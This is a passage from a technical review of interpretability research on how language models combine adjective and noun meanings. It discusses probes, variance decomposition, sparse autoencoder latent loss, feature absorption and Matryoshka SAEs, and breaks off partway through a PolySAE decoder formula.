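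Kendrick and colleagues also processed the two nouns in separate sentences and averaged the resulting vectors to form an additive prediction. At almost every layer of Llama, these averages reflected the relation less well than states from the whole compound did. In a second test, a linear model used the vectors to predict people's ratings of 18 possible relations for 60 compounds. Here the averages did nearly as well as the whole compounds for Llama and Phi-1. The likely relation in "gas lamp" is easy to guess from how people use gas and lamps, so a probe can often find such a relation without any interaction between the two words.

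*Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) tests causes as well as correlations by merging hidden states while the models are running. The method, constituent-aware pooling, replaces the states of all the tokens in a word or phrase with a single vector, such as their mean, and passes it to the remaining layers. If the model already treats the word or phrase as a unit, merging should have little effect on its performance. The models had to produce a word from its definition, a synonym or a more general term. Aljaafari and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without merging.

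The table shows how many of these correct answers the models lost on the definition task when merging the tokens within words:

| Depth of the merged layer | Llama 3 8B, mean | Llama 3 8B, last token only | GPT-2 Large, mean | GPT-2 Large, last token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 100% | 9% | 23% |
| 25% | 6% | 95% | 5% | 19% |
| 75% | 3% | 60% | 3% | 6% |
| 100% | 2% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

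Merging whole phrases also sharply reduced performance, especially on synonyms and general terms. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models combine meanings across many layers rather than at any particular one.

The smaller damage from merging in later layers only weakly supports this conclusion. Little computation remains after a late merge to use the separate tokens, so late merging should do less harm in any model. Merging also disturbs the model in other ways. When the researchers copied the merged vector back into every original position, so that the text kept its length, accuracy fell by a further 46 to 91 percentage points. Grouping tokens at random gave accuracy 8 to 55 points lower than grouping them by word. The models are therefore sensitive to which tokens belong together, even though they need to keep those tokens separate.

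The columns for the last token matter most for modified concepts, since keeping only the last state is like keeping the state at the noun and discarding the one at the adjective. Even when only the last state was kept from three quarters of the way through, Llama lost 60% of its correct answers, while GPT-2 Large lost 6%. This comparison uses pieces of words, and the large gap between the models suggests that something particular to Llama is involved. The result is still a reason not to assume that the final token of a phrase contains everything a model has computed about it.

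### Splitting the variance into main effects and interaction

Probes look for one property at a time. Another approach is to measure how much of a hidden state is interaction, whatever it represents. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, did this for words that belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They averaged the hidden states of each word in each class over many sentences and split every average into four parts:

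M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is word i's average minus μ, and β(c) is class c's average minus μ. The remainder, γ(i, c), is the interaction.

The same formula works if i is an adjective and c is a noun. Suppose that one entry of the hidden state has these invented values:

| | shovel | lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| red | 3 | 3 | 3 |
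| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

"Yellow" is 2 above the overall average of 5 and "shovel" is 1 above it, so a sum predicts 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 for "yellow shovel". The actual value is 9, so the interaction is 1. In a two-by-two grid, the interaction is always a quarter of the four-phrase comparison, here (9 − 3 − 5 + 3)/4 = 1.

To get the shares, we square each part and add up the squares over the four phrases, which gives 16 for the adjectives, 4 for the nouns and 4 for the interaction. These add up to 24, the same as the sum of the squared distances of the four values from 5, so nothing is left out or counted twice. The interaction's share is 4/24, or 17%. For a real hidden state, we would also add up the squares over all its entries.

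Real averages contain noise, because each one comes from a limited number of sentences, and this noise would make the interaction look too large. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the sentences into two halves and estimated γ separately in each. If the errors are e₁ and e₂, the dot product of the two estimates is

(γ + e₁) · (γ + e₂) = |γ|² + γ · e₁ + γ · e₂ + e₁ · e₂

The errors are independent and average zero, so the last three terms average out over many splits, leaving the true squared length of γ. Each dimension was also divided by its standard deviation, because a few dimensions of a transformer's hidden states have such large values that they would otherwise dominate the result.

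They measured six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The ranges below cover all six at the final layer:

| What varied | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb (78 words) | 66–85% | 4–8% | 10–24% |
| Subject or object (49 nouns) | 83–90% | 5–10% | 5–9% |

The interaction was below 1% before the first layer and grew with depth, as expected if the model combines the word with its context step by step. These percentages exclude differences between sentences. The interaction was only 2–8% of all variation between tokens.

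After the researchers removed the direction that all nouns and verbs share, a separate probe for each word could still tell its noun uses from its verb uses 90–94% of the time. Any consistent difference left between a word's two uses is by definition part of the interaction, so this result confirms that the interaction is reliable but adds little else.

In some of the artificial languages used to train small networks, the scores for the next token were simply the sum of one part for the word, one for its class and one for the context. Networks with a ReLU layer often learned a small interaction anyway, while purely linear networks did not. In the ReLU networks, at the largest width, the interaction's median share was about 0.6%, and it was statistically significant in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A small interaction in a language model may therefore be a by-product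 of its nonlinear layers and need not represent anything about how two meanings combine.

Houghton and colleagues did not vary adjectives, so their percentages may not carry over to adjective-noun phrases. Changing "walk" from a noun to a verb changes what can come next, whereas "shovel" is still a noun after "yellow" is added. But the method would suit a grid of, say, 30 adjectives and 30 nouns. Researchers would put all 900 phrases into the same few dozen sentences, record the hidden state at the noun and at the next word in every layer, and use different sentences for the two halves of the data.

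They could calculate the interaction for each adjective by summing |γ|² over the nouns. If adjectives differ in the way semanticists describe, the interaction should be larger for "fake" and "skilful" than for "yellow". To distinguish the modification account from the separate-unit account, they could use 25 of the nouns to fit a rule that predicts γ from the noun's vector, then test the rule on the other five.

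A full grid would also include phrases such as "wooden lemon", which hardly anyone writes. A model's state at "lemon" may represent how unexpected the word is after "wooden", and this would count as interaction even if the model only added the two meanings together. The researchers would have to check how much of the interaction remains among phrases to which the model assigns equal probability.

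## Counting dictionary latents before and after an adjective is added

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a simpler test of the additive account. If an SAE's latents stand for properties, putting "yellow" before "shovel" should switch some latents on and none off. This is the union-of-properties hypothesis of Bolik and colleagues. With S for the active set of a word or phrase, it predicts that

S(yellow shovel) ≈ S(shovel) ∪ S(yellow)

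Bolik and colleagues apply it only to adjectives that are compatible with the noun, so "fake gun" would not count against it.

### A toy model in which the union holds

They first checked that an SAE can behave this way. They made artificial 50-dimensional hidden states by adding up known features with nearly perpendicular directions. There were up to 100 features, each present independently with probability 0.2. They trained ordinary ReLU SAEs of various widths on these vectors, then gave each SAE two features, separately and together.

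If the union holds, the active set for the pair contains exactly the latents that were active for either feature. Recall (the share of expected latents that were active) and precision (the share of active latents that were expected) were mostly between 0.8 and 1. When a narrow SAE scored lower, the main reason was that expected latents were inactive. With vectors of 1,000 numbers and up to 5,000 features, narrow SAEs did badly, but scores rose sharply once there were roughly as many latents as features. With 5,000 features, some SAEs passed with fewer than 5,000 latents. Results for wide SAEs were similar when the features' directions came from a real SAE's dictionary.

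So if a hidden state is a sum of independent features, a wide SAE can usually recover the union. A failure in a real language model doesn't necessarily come from the language model itself, though, because the toy model leaves out several other possible causes. Its features are independent, but real concepts tend to occur together, as shovels do with gardens and metal. Its vectors contain nothing about grammar or position in a sentence. Its SAEs also lacked the cutoffs or limits on the number of active latents that most SAEs in the main experiment had.

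### Typicality again

Bolik and colleagues also repeated the typicality study by Shani and colleagues, using the same sentences. They recorded the set of latents active at each word and replaced the cosine with the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two sets. The index is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

The overlap measure recovered human categories about as well as the cosine or somewhat worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, the adjusted mutual information with the human categories at the best layer was 0.43 with the cosine and 0.30 with the overlap. In three of the five Gemma 3 models, the best SAE scored slightly higher than the cosine, but each of those models had six SAEs and therefore six chances to do so.

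For most categories, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and the overlap of a member with its category, such as "robin" with "bird", was also close to zero. The overlaps agreed much better with the cosines between the model's own hidden states, which is unsurprising because an SAE is trained to reconstruct those states.

The overlap also gives every latent the same weight, so a latent for flying counts no more than one that marks a word as following "a". Weighting latents by diagnosticity, as the selective modification model does with attributes, might make the overlap match the ratings better.

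### The lost-latent rate

For the main experiment, Bolik and colleagues built 200 chains of phrases from a hand-made list of nouns, each with five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. Each chain starts with the bare noun and adds one adjective at a time. They inserted every phrase into "This is a ___." and recorded the active set at the noun in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

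Their measure is the lost-latent rate,

R = |S(t₀) \ S(t_k)| / |S(t₀)|

where t₀ is the bare noun, t_k is the phrase with k adjectives, and the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". R is the share of the bare noun's latents that are no longer active at the noun in the longer phrase.

Here is a small example with invented latents and values. Suppose a latent counts as active if its value is above 1:

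| Latent | "shovel" | "yellow shovel" |
|---|---|---|
| digging tools | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| gardens | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| noun straight after "a" | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| metal objects | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| yellow things | 0 | 5.0 |

Four latents are active for "shovel". Two of them, one for metal objects and one for a noun directly after "a", are inactive for "yellow shovel". R is therefore 2/4, or 50%, whereas the union hypothesis predicts 0%.

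In the real models, R was typically between 20% and 60%. After one adjective, it was lower in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in deep ones. R rose by roughly 20 percentage points from the first adjective to the fifth, mostly early in that sequence. When the researchers compared each phrase with the one before it in the chain, the first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

Bolik and colleagues suggest that the first adjective turns a bare noun into a described one, and that the model fits later adjectives into that existing description. A simpler explanation is that the first adjective changes the noun's grammatical context more than later ones do. The noun follows "a" in "This is a shovel" but follows an adjective in all the longer phrases. A latent that is active on nouns directly after "a" would therefore switch off when the first adjective is added and stay off as more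 are added.

The rate tests only half of the union hypothesis. Its formula does not include S(yellow), so R would be 0% even if no latent for "yellow" became active at the noun. Bolik and colleagues would have had to measure S(yellow) separately, and it is not obvious where. If the model moves colour information to the noun through a matrix, as in the echo features of Wattenberg and Viégas, the latents for yellow at the noun could differ from those at the word "yellow".

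### Where the lost latents went

Bolik and colleagues next looked for the lost latents in earlier layers. For the same phrase, they applied the SAE from the layer where the latent was missing to the hidden states of all earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active earlier, usually at the noun. The share was lower in early and late layers. In other models, the share was roughly 40% (Llama) and 80% (Mistral).

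They conclude that the model had used many of the lost latents earlier in its computation, so the loss may be partly due to examining only one layer. This is plausible, but an SAE trained on one layer may give unreliable results on another, and checking more layers gives each latent more chances to appear. A useful comparison would be how often randomly chosen latents pass the same test.

They also checked each lost latent's value before the cutoff was applied. A clearly negative value means the hidden state now points away from the latent's direction, which they interpret as the model suppressing it. A value near zero means the hidden state has almost no component in that direction. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero at the noun, and few were negative.

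For Gemma's SAEs, "near zero" covers every value from −θ to θ, where θ is the latent's own cutoff. In the example above, the cutoff is 1, so the latent for metal objects, which has fallen to 0.9, and the latent for nouns after "a", which has fallen to 0.2, would both count as near zero. The 80% figure is therefore evidence against active suppression, but it does not distinguish latents that narrowly missed the cutoff from latents that fell almost to zero.

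The other models did not all follow this pattern. In Mistral, almost all the lost latents that had been active earlier had negative values. In GPT-2 Small, most had clearly positive values, probably because its SAEs use TopK, which can turn off a latent with a positive value if enough others have higher ones.

Another possible cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one. Gemma's SAEs are all Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, and they lost latents in much the same way as the others. Bolik and colleagues infer that absorption is not the main cause. However, none of the other SAEs were trained on Gemma, so a difference between the models could have hidden a difference between the SAE types.

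### Losing latents from a plain sum

Adding an adjective can turn off some of a noun's SAE latents even if the model's hidden states are perfectly additive. Suppose "yellow" adds the same vector a to the hidden state of every noun. This changes z_i, the value of latent i before the cutoff, by w_i · a, where w_i is the latent's row of encoder weights. The change is negative for some latents. If such a latent was only slightly above its cutoff for "shovel", it will be off for "yellow shovel". So the union hypothesis is stricter than the additive account, and its failure does not refute that account.

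The values before the cutoff would make a better test. Under the additive account, the change w_i · a does not depend on the noun, so for every latent

z_i(yellow shovel) − z_i(red shovel) − z_i(yellow lemon) + z_i(red lemon) = 0

This is the same four-phrase comparison, measured along one latent's encoder direction. It requires no cutoff, but the same adjectives must be used with several nouns.

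Bolik and colleagues considered a version of this problem, which they call interference. To see how much loss it could cause, they added as many as 2,000 randomly chosen directions from the SAE's dictionary to the hidden state for a bare noun. In the Gemma models, directions with positive weights caused losses about as large as a real adjective does in some early and middle layers, but these losses did not grow with depth as they did with real adjectives. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, random directions caused high losses whether the weights were positive, negative or mixed. The researchers conclude that interference may contribute to the loss but does not fully explain it.

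That experiment is hard to interpret because the added vector was scaled to be as long as the hidden state. A real adjective may change the state by much less or in a less random direction, so the size of these losses and their pattern across layers don't show what "yellow" would do in an additive model.

### Cutoffs and limits on the number of latents

The lost-latent rate also doesn't account for how strongly each latent was active. In the small example, the latent for metal objects fell only from 1.2 to 0.9 but counts as a complete loss. If the latent for digging tools had fallen from 9.0 to 1.1, it would have counted as fully preserved. The two lost latents make up half of the active set but only 24% of its total activation (4.2 of 17.2). If the losses in real data are concentrated among weak latents, a rate weighted by activation would be much lower than 20–60%.

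Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, give a reason to expect this. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small and compared the active latents for 295 text-paraphrase pairs that they had checked by hand for matching meaning. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens in each text. They sorted the latents selected for the original text into eight equal groups by how far each was above the cutoff. In the group closest to the cutoff, 94% of latents were not selected for the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it.

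The average over the eight groups is 51%, which is as large as the losses Bolik and colleagues found after one adjective. Some of these latents may have been among the top 128 with a value of zero or less, and so not really active to begin with. A paraphrase also changes the words, so latents that track particular words should change. Even so, about half of the latents an SAE selects can evidently change while the meaning of the text stays the same. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the latents that dropped out represent concepts people would recognise.

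Limits on the number of active latents cause further losses. If a TopK SAE keeps K latents active and m of them are new, it must drop m old ones, so R is at least m/K. With K = 32 and eight new latents, R is at least 25%, regardless of what the model computes.

The Gemma SAEs have a softer limit. As McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2*, they trained these SAEs to minimise

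‖x̂ − x‖² + λ(2/L)(‖F(x)‖₀ − L)²

where ‖F(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents and L is a target for that number. For the SAEs behind the main results of Bolik and colleagues, the target was between 60 and 150. Suppose it is 100 and "shovel" already has 100 active latents. Adding 10 for "yellow" would then cost 2λ, and adding 20 would cost 8λ. Replacing old latents with new ones costs nothing in this term, so training discourages unions, although it does not rule them out.

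A limit of this kind cannot fully explain the losses, because Mistral's SAEs use a plain ReLU with no target number of active latents and lost latents at a similar rate. Estimating how much the limits matter in the other models would require knowing how many latents each adjective switched on as well as off.

### When only the context changes

Going from "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" changes the concept, but it also moves the noun one place later and puts it after an adjective instead of an article. To find out how much of the loss is due to the changes in context, researchers need a control that changes the context but keeps the concept the same. Bolik and colleagues include no such control in the paper or its appendices, and the nearest thing there is the experiment with random directions. Without one, there is no way to tell what value of R to expect when the concept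 stays the same.

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, come close to supplying it, although they did not study adjectives. They made several kinds of change to 1,000 prompts, while leaving one target phrase in each prompt untouched. They then recorded the active set at the last token of that phrase, using 27 SAEs from eight models. One of their measures has the same formula as the lost-latent rate:

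| Change to the prompt | Example | Active latents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence in front | a sentence about an office window | 47% |
| Distracting text in front | a note about bicycles to ignore | 49% |
| Instruction in front | a request to restate the text | 45% |
| Format label | "Prompt:" | 48% |
| Extra punctuation | a comma after "tickets" | 19% |
| Different word elsewhere | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 13% |

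All the changes to the surrounding context turned off nearly half of the active latents, even though the target phrase stayed the same and the added text had little or nothing to do with it. Small edits within the sentence turned off far fewer.

It is not clear which row is the fairest comparison for an adjective. An adjective is a single word, like the smaller edits, but it is right next to the noun and shifts its position, as the added context does. Most of a 50% loss would be due to the adjective's meaning if the right baseline is 13%, but almost none would be if it is 48%. The prompts were also longer than "This is a shovel", and many of the SAEs kept fewer latents active than the ones Bolik and colleagues used for their main results. A proper control would have to use the same SAEs and sentences.

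Mei and Ma picked out the latents that responded most consistently to one kind of change, such as added context, then tested them on new examples of that change. These latents moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for a matched random selection. Some latents therefore seem to respond systematically to context or format, and an adjective could switch off such latents without affecting the noun's meaning.

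A second experiment suggests that a concept can still be read from a model's latents when many of them change. The two researchers trained linear classifiers to detect harmful requests from the latents of a Gemma and a Llama model, then changed the context and format as before. After every kind of change, the classifiers still ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 90% of the time. Between 4% and 10% of their yes-or-no decisions changed, so the concept was slightly affected.

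### Do people keep all of a noun's properties?

Bolik and colleagues describe their result as a mismatch between changes in the active set and human judgements of conceptual change. They had human ratings to compare with for typicality, but they did not collect any for the adjective chains. Instead, they assumed that "yellow" changes only a shovel's colour.

That is a safe assumption about membership, but the latents are supposed to represent properties, and the modifier effect shows that people are less confident in a noun's usual properties once it is modified. The first unusual modifier causes most of the drop in confidence, as it does with the latents. We can't convert a drop in ratings into a percentage of latents, and being less confident in a property is not the same as losing it. But a representation that kept every property of "shovel" at full strength would also differ from people's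 judgements. A failed union therefore doesn't by itself mean that the network's concepts differ from people's.

People may not carry a noun's properties over to a phrase automatically. Strößner (2021), in *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements*, tested phrases such as "dirty pans", where background knowledge should stop people from assuming a usual property of the noun (here, that pans are used for frying). If the noun's properties passed to the phrase automatically, they should still have influenced the ratings somewhat. She found no evidence that they did, and concludes that people infer a phrase's properties after they have understood it. The timing study by McElree, Murphy and Ochoa suggests the opposite, because the noun's own properties became available before the new ones.

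The human experiments also suggest better controls for the SAE experiment. According to Strößner, other researchers found lower ratings even when the modifier was a meaningless word. In another study, people first accepted a statement about bottles, then estimated that it was true of 96% of bottles but only 88% of "normal bottles". A normal bottle is hardly a different kind of bottle, so part of the drop seems to come from adding any word. Researchers could measure the lost-latent rate for "normal shovel" and for a nonsense adjective, then subtract each from the rate for "yellow shovel". They could also lengthen the sentence without modifying the noun, as in "I think this is a shovel".

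### Which lost latents to examine

Even after subtracting a baseline, the count would not distinguish important losses from unimportant ones. The representation of a shovel could lose a latent for nouns after "a" with no effect on the concept, but losing the latent for digging tools would matter a great deal. Researchers therefore need to know what the lost latents represent.

Bolik and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o-mini could describe the lost latents. It did slightly worse for lost latents than for preserved ones, but the difference was small compared with the variation between latents. This test measures how easy the latents are to describe, but not whether they concern shovels, grammar or position. Sorting the descriptions by topic could answer that question.

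In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on a large share of tokens, and found that some track position in the text and others track parts of speech. An adjective could switch off latents like these without changing the concept. Gemma's SAEs probably contain few such dense latents, because McDougall and colleagues penalised frequent latents during training and report that they could eliminate those active more than 10% of the time. Rarer latents could still carry information about grammar or position, for instance by responding only to nouns for tools straight after "a".

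The latents that matter for the union hypothesis respond to shovels in many different sentences but not to lemons or spoons in the same sentences. Researchers could first find them using bare nouns, then add "yellow" and measure how many switch off and how far their values fall. If these latents stay on and the ones that switch off are others, the union holds for the shovel concept, even if R is 50%.

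If some of the noun's latents do switch off when an adjective is added, a probe could help explain why. Suppose the latent for digging tools is off for "yellow shovel", but a probe trained on other phrases can still detect "digging tool" in the hidden state. Then the model has kept the property, and the SAE has failed to show it. If the probe also fails, the model has probably changed how it represents the noun.

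Losing the latent for metal objects would be the most interesting change. A typical yellow shovel is probably plastic, so a model that represents it as less likely to be metal may be doing much what people do. To check this, researchers would need to ask people which properties of a shovel become less likely when it is yellow, then test whether the latents for those properties are the ones that weaken.

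It would also help to compare which latents different adjectives switch off or weaken. If "yellow", "old" and "heavy" all switch off the same latents at "shovel", the cause is probably the presence of an adjective rather than its meaning. If "yellow" weakens the latent for metal at "shovel" but not at "coin", while "old" does not weaken it at either noun, the effect depends on the particular adjective and noun, as the modification account predicts.

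## Why dictionaries learn units for combinations, and attempts to prevent it

If a "shovel" latent turns off after "yellow", the dictionary may have another latent for yellow shovels that turns on in its place. This latent does not establish the separate-unit account, because the dictionary can have a unit for a combination even if the model doesn't. For example, an SAE can learn a "blue square" latent from a model that stores only "blue" plus "square", because the combined latent makes the SAE's code sparser.

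### The cost of two latents and of one

Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" with perpendicular unit vectors b and s, and its hidden state for a blue square is exactly x = b + s. An SAE with a latent for each direction reconstructs x by setting both latents to 1. An SAE with one latent for the combination, whose direction is (b + s)/√2, reconstructs x by setting that latent to √2. Dividing by √2 gives the combined direction length 1. SAE training often requires this because longer directions would let an SAE lower its activations without changing its reconstruction.

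| | Two separate latents | One combined latent |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Summed activation | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |

Both codes reconstruct the hidden state perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term. Using the combined latent lowers that term by 29% if it penalizes total activation and by half if it penalizes the number of active latents. In a TopK SAE, which limits how many latents can be active, using the combined latent leaves room for one more to represent something else.

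Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary may have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two at a time. A larger one may have nine, one for each coloured shape, and use one at a time. These are Olah's compositional and local codes again, but here the model is the same in both cases and only the dictionary differs. The model's hidden states fit the additive account exactly, since

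(blue + square) − (red + square) − (blue + circle) + (red + circle) = 0

Someone who read only the larger dictionary would still find nine separate units.

### When separate latents win

A combined latent takes up room that the dictionary could use for something else. Suppose "blue" and "square" occur independently, each in 5% of inputs, so that both occur in 0.25%. With a sparsity weight of λ = 0.1, an extra latent for the pair lowers the average loss by

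0.1 × (2 − 1.41) × 0.0025 ≈ 0.00015

If the SAE instead used that latent for a missing feature that occurs in 1% of inputs, it would remove a squared error of 1 on those inputs and add a penalty of 0.1. That lowers the average loss by 0.009, about 60 times as much. Separate latents are therefore better for rare and independent features until the dictionary has latents to spare. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this in a toy model, where an SAE with four latents perfectly recovered four features that occurred independently.

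With the same λ, however, a latent for a common pair, one that occurs in 20% of inputs, reduces the loss more than a latent for any missing feature that occurs in fewer than about 1.3%. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, an essay that made this argument early, warns that an SAE may therefore learn two common features and their combination but miss a rarer feature. A bigger dictionary doesn't necessarily help, because it also has room for more combinations. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE could have a latent for every possible input, which would make it perfectly accurate and perfectly sparse but would discard all the structure in the data.

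Separate latents also work better when the two features vary in strength. If "blue" has strength 1 and "square" has strength 0.5, the combined latent alone reconstructs each at 0.75, with a squared error of 0.125. Adding a "blue" latent removes the error, and the activations then sum to 1.21, compared with 1.5 for separate "blue" and "square" latents. But both options use two active latents, so the combined latent has no advantage in an SAE that measures sparsity by the number of active latents.

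### What trained autoencoders learn

Leask and colleagues cite toy experiments from 2024 designed to produce composed latents. The experiments used four features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes, and each input had one colour and one shape. A small network stored the features in two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on the network's hidden states mostly learned the diagonals, which correspond to pairs such as "blue square". In the first dataset, only one of five SAEs found even one of the original features.

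In that dataset, however, the colour and the shape always had equal strength. Readers objected that every hidden state therefore lay on a diagonal, and that nothing in the data identified the original axes. One of the experimenters agreed that the dataset did not contain the features they had intended. The SAEs were therefore arguably right to learn units for the combinations.

In a second dataset, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, and the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. Sparsity can explain this too, because rebuilding the data from the original four directions takes an average summed activation of 1, while with the diagonals the sum is √2 times the larger strength, or 0.94 on average. When three quarters of the inputs had only one feature, more of the SAEs found the original features, but not reliably. Two dimensions are an extreme case, because the two shapes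 point in exactly opposite directions.

The arithmetic shows which solution the training objective favours, but training may not reach it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with nested features, where the exact objective should favour merging. None of the SAEs merged features or recovered the full set. They rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but used about ten times as many active latents as there were active features, and most of their directions did not closely match any true feature. So a real dictionary may also contain latents that represent neither parts nor combinations.

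### Splitting and absorption

Two related problems occur when one feature is a special case of another. The first is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a general one. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B with one latent for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". Together the two latents still cover the general feature, so this kind of splitting does little harm as long as researchers find all the narrower latents.

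Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, one latent responds to words that begin with S but not to "short", which activates a separate latent specific to that word. This latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to a "starts with S" probe as the main latent's is, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of the property. When Chanin and colleagues set this latent to zero, the model's ability to name the first letter fell far more than when they removed any other latent. When they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero had little effect. The model was therefore still using the property on "short", even though the latent that seemed to represent it was off.

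Training for sparsity favors absorption for the same reason it favors a latent for blue squares. If a specific feature never occurs without the general one, the SAE can use one latent for the general feature alone and another for the two together. Unlike adding a blue-square latent, this takes no more latents than representing the two features separately, and only one latent is active when both features occur. In the toy model, once one feature occurred only when another did, the SAE stopped recovering the two separately and learned this pair of latents instead. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

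Modified nouns have this structure, since every yellow shovel is a shovel. A latent for yellow shovels could therefore absorb the "shovel" direction. The "shovel" latent would then stay off even though the hidden state still contained "shovel".

### Taking the latents apart

If the latents of a large dictionary are combinations, they should split into parts. Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of a first SAE's latents. The first SAE had 49,152 latents for the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE learned to rebuild each latent's direction from a dictionary of 2,304 simpler directions, using about four at a time.

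This decomposition of the latents explained 55% of their variance. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain less than a tenth of a random vector of this size, so the latents clearly share parts. The parts often make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, while guessing would get 20%. The parts were less convincing as a definition of the Android operating system, whose latent split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

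The parts also resembled the latents of a smaller SAE, with 3,072 latents, trained directly on GPT-2. This suggests that larger dictionaries contain many combinations of what smaller ones keep separate. They also contain new information, because adding some of their latents to a smaller SAE improved its reconstructions. No single dictionary size therefore gives a complete list of indivisible units, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports a similar trade-off in image models. Larger dictionaries matched human labels better, but their latents could respond less reliably when one attribute of an image changed, for example from a solid belly to a striped one.

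The meta-SAE's success is some evidence against the separate-unit account, because the latents would not share parts if the model had an unrelated vector v_AN for every combination. But the meta-SAE also has a sparsity limit, so its 2,304 directions may not be the model's parts either. The 45% of the variance it leaves unexplained could be interaction, or parts that the dictionary was too small to include.

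Researchers could test phrases more directly by taking the SAE latents for four combinations, such as "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", multiplying each latent's direction by its usual activation, and computing the four-phrase comparison. The result should be close to zero if each latent just represents the sum of the model's vectors for the two concepts, but the terms should not cancel if the model has a separate vector for each combination.

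Even a result of zero would not show whether the rest of the model uses "blue square" as two features or as one. A hidden state that equals b + s is the same vector under either description, so no dictionary trained on a single layer can show which is right. The answer depends on whether later layers respond to blue and to square separately or only to the pair.

### Discouraging combinations during training

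One way to discourage composed latents is to penalise latents whose directions are similar. The directions for "blue square" and "red square" share the "square" part and have a cosine of 0.5, while those for "blue" and "red" may be at right angles. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* proposed such a penalty, and when a reader tried it on a one-layer model, the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828. But a model's own features may be similar to each other, and the penalty would push these apart too. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a more selective version, which trains a small second dictionary alongside the main one and penalises any latent that the second dictionary can rebuild from a few parts.

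Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, change the training task instead. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents so that its first 2,048 latents had to rebuild the hidden state on their own. The first 6,144 had to do the same, and so on through five nested sizes. Leaving out a small auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors:

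Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. To see why this helps, suppose the smallest dictionary has room for only six latents. Six latents for coloured shapes would rebuild six of the nine combinations and do badly on the other three, whereas three colours and three shapes rebuild all nine. The early latents therefore tend to be general. Later latents can be more specific, but they cannot take over the work of the early ones, because the smaller dictionaries have to manage without them.

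Bussmann and colleagues compared the result with an ordinary SAE on Gemma 2 2B, both with an average of 40 active latents:

| | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The reduction in absorption is large, but the first two measures concern the first letters of words, which form a hierarchy and are not combinations like "blue square". For composition, the researchers measured how similar each latent's direction was to its nearest neighbour's. The similarity was considerably lower in Matryoshka SAEs, which fits the explanation but is indirect evidence.

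Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that the latents in Matryoshka SAEs can still be redundant or composed. They retrained a Matryoshka SAE seven times, each time keeping only the latents that mattered most to the model's next-word predictions. Of the dictionary's roughly 65,000 latents, 197 made it into the final core. The Gemma SAEs that Bolik and colleagues tested were also Matryoshka SAEs, and they still lost many noun latents.

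### A decoder with products

The repairs so far keep the decoder's assumption that a hidden state is a sum of latents. *PolySAE* drops it. The encoder is the usual one, but the decoder adds terms for pairs and triples of latents:

x̂ = b + Σ A_i z_i + λ₂ Σ B_ij z_i z_j + λ₃ Σ Γ_ijk z_i z_j z_k

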